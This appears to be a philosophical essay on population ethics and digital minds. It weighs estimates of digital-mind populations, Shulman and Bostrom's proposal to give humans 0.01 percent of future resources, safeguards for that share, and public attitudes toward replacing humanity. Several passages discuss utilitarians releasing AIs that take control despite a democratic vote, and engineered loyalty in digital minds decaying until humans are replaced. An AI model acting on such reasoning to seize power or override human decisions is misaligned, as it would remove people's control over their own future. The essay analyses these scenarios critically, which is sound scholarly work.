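Derek Shiller argued in 2017 for replacing humanity. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a January 2026 paper for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, he instead counts AI systems that seem to have minds, whether or not they are conscious. To be counted, a system must have several, but not necessarily all, of these traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence.

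Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. In the first, based on demand, he lists possible uses, such as virtual friends, therapists and office workers, and predicts how many people will adopt each. In the second, based on supply, he projects the total computing power of AI chips and assumes that a small part, such as 0.01 percent, will run digital minds. Together, the estimates suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but the 95 percent confidence interval covers several orders of magnitude. Shiller expects people's interest in such systems to limit their numbers more than computing power will.

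The count may also exaggerate how much these minds do. Shiller estimates that a virtual friend would be active for six hours a week, so a billion of them would be active for about as many hours as 54 million people who are awake sixteen hours a day.

Neither study shows that vast digital welfare will exist. Billions of digital minds would be comparable to the human population, and Shiller doesn't claim that any of them would feel anything. Even the survey's trillion is far below the 10^20 lives in the running example. If a trillion digital minds each lived for a century and were then replaced, they would take ten billion years to reach that total. Larger populations or faster minds could reach it much sooner, but neither study forecasts them.

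*Digital minds are most of what matters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that digital minds could take so few resources to run, and space has so many resources, that even a low probability of their existence makes their expected welfare far exceed everyone else's. But this reasoning faces the problems of fanaticism, and it requires an estimate of how good digital lives would be as well as how many there could be.

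The post also points out that nearly all the resources that could be turned into value are beyond Earth, which raises the stakes but makes conflict less necessary. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth, so humans could keep all the light that reaches Earth and leave digital minds almost all of the Sun's output and all the output of other stars.

### The three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the future's resources:

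- **A:** 100 percent to humans.
- **B:** 100 percent to super-beneficiaries.
- **C:** 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans.

On the total view, they say, C is about 99.99 percent as good as B, which follows if digital welfare is proportional to resources. They also suggest that, from an ordinary human perspective, C may be more than 90 percent as good as A, because total wealth would be many orders of magnitude greater than it is today. The second figure is harder to check because it depends on how human satisfaction changes with wealth.

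Suppose the human population stays the same. Let *r* be humanity's resources as a multiple of what it has now, and let human satisfaction be *r*/(*r* + 1). Satisfaction is then half its maximum today and levels off as *r* grows. The table compares A and C for different amounts of growth in total resources.

| Growth in total resources | Satisfaction under A | Satisfaction under C | C as a percentage of A |
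|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.02% |
| 10,000 times | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 90,000 times | 0.99999 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 1 million times | 0.999999 | 0.99 | 99% |

So the 90 percent figure is reasonable if resources grow about 90,000 times and satisfaction levels off like this. Growth on that scale would be possible in space, where humanity's 0.01 percent of the Sun's output alone would be about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

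The result is much worse for humans if their satisfaction keeps rising by the same amount with every tenfold increase in wealth, because C always leaves them four tenfold increases behind A. If resources grew a millionfold, A would give humans six steps of improvement over today and C would give them two, so C would be only a third as good for them. C would be 90 percent as good as A only if resources grew by a factor of 10^40.

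Total resources must grow 10,000-fold before a 0.01 percent share is worth as much as everything humans have now. At 3 percent annual growth, that takes about 310 years. If the division took effect much sooner, people would starve, so humans would need a guaranteed minimum until the economy was large enough.

The calculation also assumes that people care how well humans live, not how many there are. For someone who wants as many happy human lives as possible, C would mean losing 99.99 percent of them. But Frick and others who value humanity's continued existence don't think humanity's value grows in proportion to its population.

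Shulman and Bostrom recommend C mainly as a compromise to agree on before anyone knows who will prevail. Suppose that without an agreement the outcome will be either A or B. If supporters of the total view consider A almost worthless compared with B, they should prefer a guarantee of C unless B is more than 99.99 percent likely. If defenders of humanity consider B worthless and C 90 percent as good as A, they should prefer the guarantee unless A is more than 90 percent likely. Both sides therefore gain from the agreement whenever the probability of B is between 10 and 99.99 percent.

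They would also include a term to prevent the creation of digital minds with superhumanly bad lives, even if humans have to give something up. Humanity can thrive without such minds, and almost every moral view condemns creating them.

### Whom utilitarians would choose

*Suicidal Compassion*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that utilitarians who would reserve a sliver of the cosmos for humans still put AIs first. It says that AIs would get the rest while "humans get to live in a terrarium", and that utilitarians forced to choose between the two would almost certainly choose AIs.

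That is true of anyone who accepts only the total view. But Shulman and Bostrom recommend C partly because the total view may be wrong, so the size of the human share doesn't show what they would do if forced to choose. People can also make fair agreements when each side would rather have everything, as when two sisters divide an inheritance. And the terrarium would be large, with more than 200,000 times the sunlight that Earth receives.

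The commentary's more careful argument, that concern for digital welfare could lead a developer to accept more extinction risk, is harder to answer. Suppose a cautious plan has a 90 percent chance of leading to C, and a reckless plan has a 90.1 percent chance of leading to B, with no humans. If either plan fails, there are no digital minds. On the total view, the reckless plan is better, because it is worth 90.1 percent of B and the cautious plan is worth 89.99 percent. It would still be better if it raised the chance of a digital future by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A developer who reasons this way may sincerely prefer C to a gamble between A and B, yet can't be trusted to protect humans when doing so makes the digital future slightly less likely.

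The commentary gives the example of a democratic vote to limit the power of AIs. Utilitarians who think the limits would prevent too much future welfare might release AIs that could take control, even at some risk to humanity. As evidence that this could happen, the commentary describes personal and professional ties between AI companies and effective altruism. These ties show that utilitarian ideas have some influence in the industry, but not that anybody there would override a vote. The commentary also concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction.

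### Keeping the human share

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which both populations do well than to keep either from mistreating the other later. Humans will control the hardware at first and could treat digital minds as tools. Later, humans would be more vulnerable. Competition might push wages down to what it costs to run a digital mind, which may be too little for a human to live on. Humans would then depend on property and public support, which a digital majority could vote to take away.

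One safeguard is to restrict reproduction and voting. Shulman and Bostrom test whether this would be unfair to digital minds by asking what we would accept for humans with similar abilities. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births with permits, or require parents to set aside money for each child. If people could make exact copies of themselves, the law might make them share their vote with the copies. By this reasoning, similar rules for digital minds needn't be discriminatory. But sharing votes works best for copies, and if companies created a hundred billion different digital minds, it is less clear whose vote they should share.

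Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. Humans would no longer need to be powerful, but this commitment would have to survive every change of generation. Suppose developers replace digital minds with a new version every week, and each replacement has a 99.99 percent chance of preserving the commitment. The commitment would then have about a 59 percent chance of lasting a century and about a half a percent chance of lasting a thousand years. The real odds could be much better, because loyal minds might notice and correct a mistake, but an arrangement that failed after a thousand years would still only have delayed the replacement of humans.

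Digital minds might also object morally to the division, because each human could have far more than each digital mind even if humanity's total share were tiny. If ten billion humans share 0.01 percent of resources and 10^20 digital minds alive at the same time share the rest, each human has about a million times as much as each digital mind. That inequality would be hard to justify to a mind that faced deletion for lack of energy. The best way to avoid the problem is to create no more digital minds than their share can support well, which requires setting limits before the population grows.

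### Designing minds to agree

A majority of digital minds would probably have to be designed to support the human share reliably. Shulman and Bostrom compare humans in such a world to minorities that societies already support at some expense, including the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They think the arrangement would be easier to defend if the digital minds endorsed it.

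However, if digital minds are designed to consent, their consent is poor evidence that the terms are fair. Designers who could make them content with 99.99 percent of resources could presumably make them content with 1 percent. The division has to be fair for some other reason, and the digital minds' agreement can then make it more stable and spare them resentment.

Deciding in advance what another person will want is also troubling. Parents teach their children to respect existing customs, but many people would object if parents used genetic engineering to instil that respect. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds differ from children in two ways. First, an AI may have no default preferences to leave alone, since programmers have to give it some. Second, an engineered child might have deeper desires that conflict with the added one, and suffer from guilt or frustration. A digital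 mind's desires could be more unified, or its concern for humans could be so light that it hardly interfered with the rest of its life.

The second reply is more convincing. Having to choose someone's preferences doesn't entitle you to choose the ones that benefit you. But a mild wish to leave humans their small share seems no worse than many of the attachments people grow up with, and giving a mind that wish is very different from designing a contented servant. Neither reply covers emulations, though. An emulation starts with the preferences of the person it copies, so nobody has to choose them, and changing them without permission would be much like altering an existing person's mind.

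### What people say in surveys

No one seems to have published a survey that directly measures whether people would accept human extinction for the sake of a larger and happier digital population. Some surveys cover closely related questions. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US adults, collecting 3,500 responses across 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI, and 38 percent supported legal rights for it. This suggests that many Americans would prefer not to create digital minds at all, which would leave all resources to humans. But people may support a ban because they fear for their own safety or want to prevent AI suffering, so we can't infer from this result how they weigh human survival against digital happiness.

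*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed samples of the UK public, the US public and UK students, 2,507 people in all, about human extinction. Participants thought that extinction needs to be prevented, but they didn't generally find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wipes humanity out but allows it to recover. Some changes to the question made more of them see it that way. The result seems to suggest that most people think first of the deaths and only later, if at all, of the loss of humanity as a whole. A peaceful replacement involves no such deaths, so it would test people's attitudes to that loss much better than a catastrophe does.

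In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, reported in *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola et al. (2022) found that people prefer populations with higher total welfare and populations with higher average welfare. A huge population of very happy digital minds would do better than humanity on both measures. This doesn't show that people would favour replacing humanity, because participants were comparing populations of people, and those who value humanity for its own sake had no reason to mention it.

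Even a direct survey would show only what people believe, but it would help in judging whether a division could win public support and whether governments that agreed to one would represent their citizens' views.

### Who can accept the division

A supporter of the total view would reject C if they could be certain of getting B. In the running example, 0.01 percent of digital welfare is 10^16 happy lives, and humans could produce far less welfare with the same resources. Adding an *H* of 10^15 doesn't change this, because the digital welfare given up for the human share is ten times *H*. An *H* of that size would justify a share of only about 0.001 percent, assuming that humanity could survive on that. People who hold either view can still accept C as a compromise when B is far from certain.

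If the value of welfare has a ceiling, sharing with humans lowers the value of the outcome very little. With the earlier ceiling of 10^12, reducing the digital population from 10^20 by 0.01 percent loses about the value of one happy life, so even a very small *H* would favour keeping humans. Hong's group prioritarianism also supports sharing over replacement, although humans' share depends on his choice of curve.

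If humanity's existence has lexical priority, C is better than B, and also better than A if humanity is equally safe in A and C. But A is better than C if living beside powerful digital minds raises the risk of extinction even slightly and they don't reduce other risks by more. Someone who accepts lexical priority can therefore support a division in theory but oppose every actual attempt to create one.

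Many deontologists could accept a division that respected everyone's property and gave digital minds fair access to unclaimed resources, though they might deny that anyone has the right to divide up the universe by percentages. The division could also be compatible with person-affecting views that forbid harming existing people for the sake of extra ones, provided that it left existing people no worse off. With enough growth, it would leave them much better off.

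Other people would reject C on principle. A strict egalitarian who thinks every mind should have an equal share can't accept a millionfold difference between humans and digital minds. Accelerationists, as AI Frontiers describes them, want to maximise intelligence and see superhuman AIs as humanity's rightful heirs, so they have little reason to reserve anything for humans. Agar's argument, by contrast, supports never creating beings whose claims could overwhelm ours, and a promise that they will leave us a small share may not reassure him.

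Some defenders of human nature would object even if the promise were certain to be kept. If they value humans governing themselves and shaping their own future, then a comfortable life that depends on the goodwill of more powerful minds lacks an important kind of self-government. More resources wouldn't restore it, but a division that gave humans secure authority over their own territory might preserve much of it.
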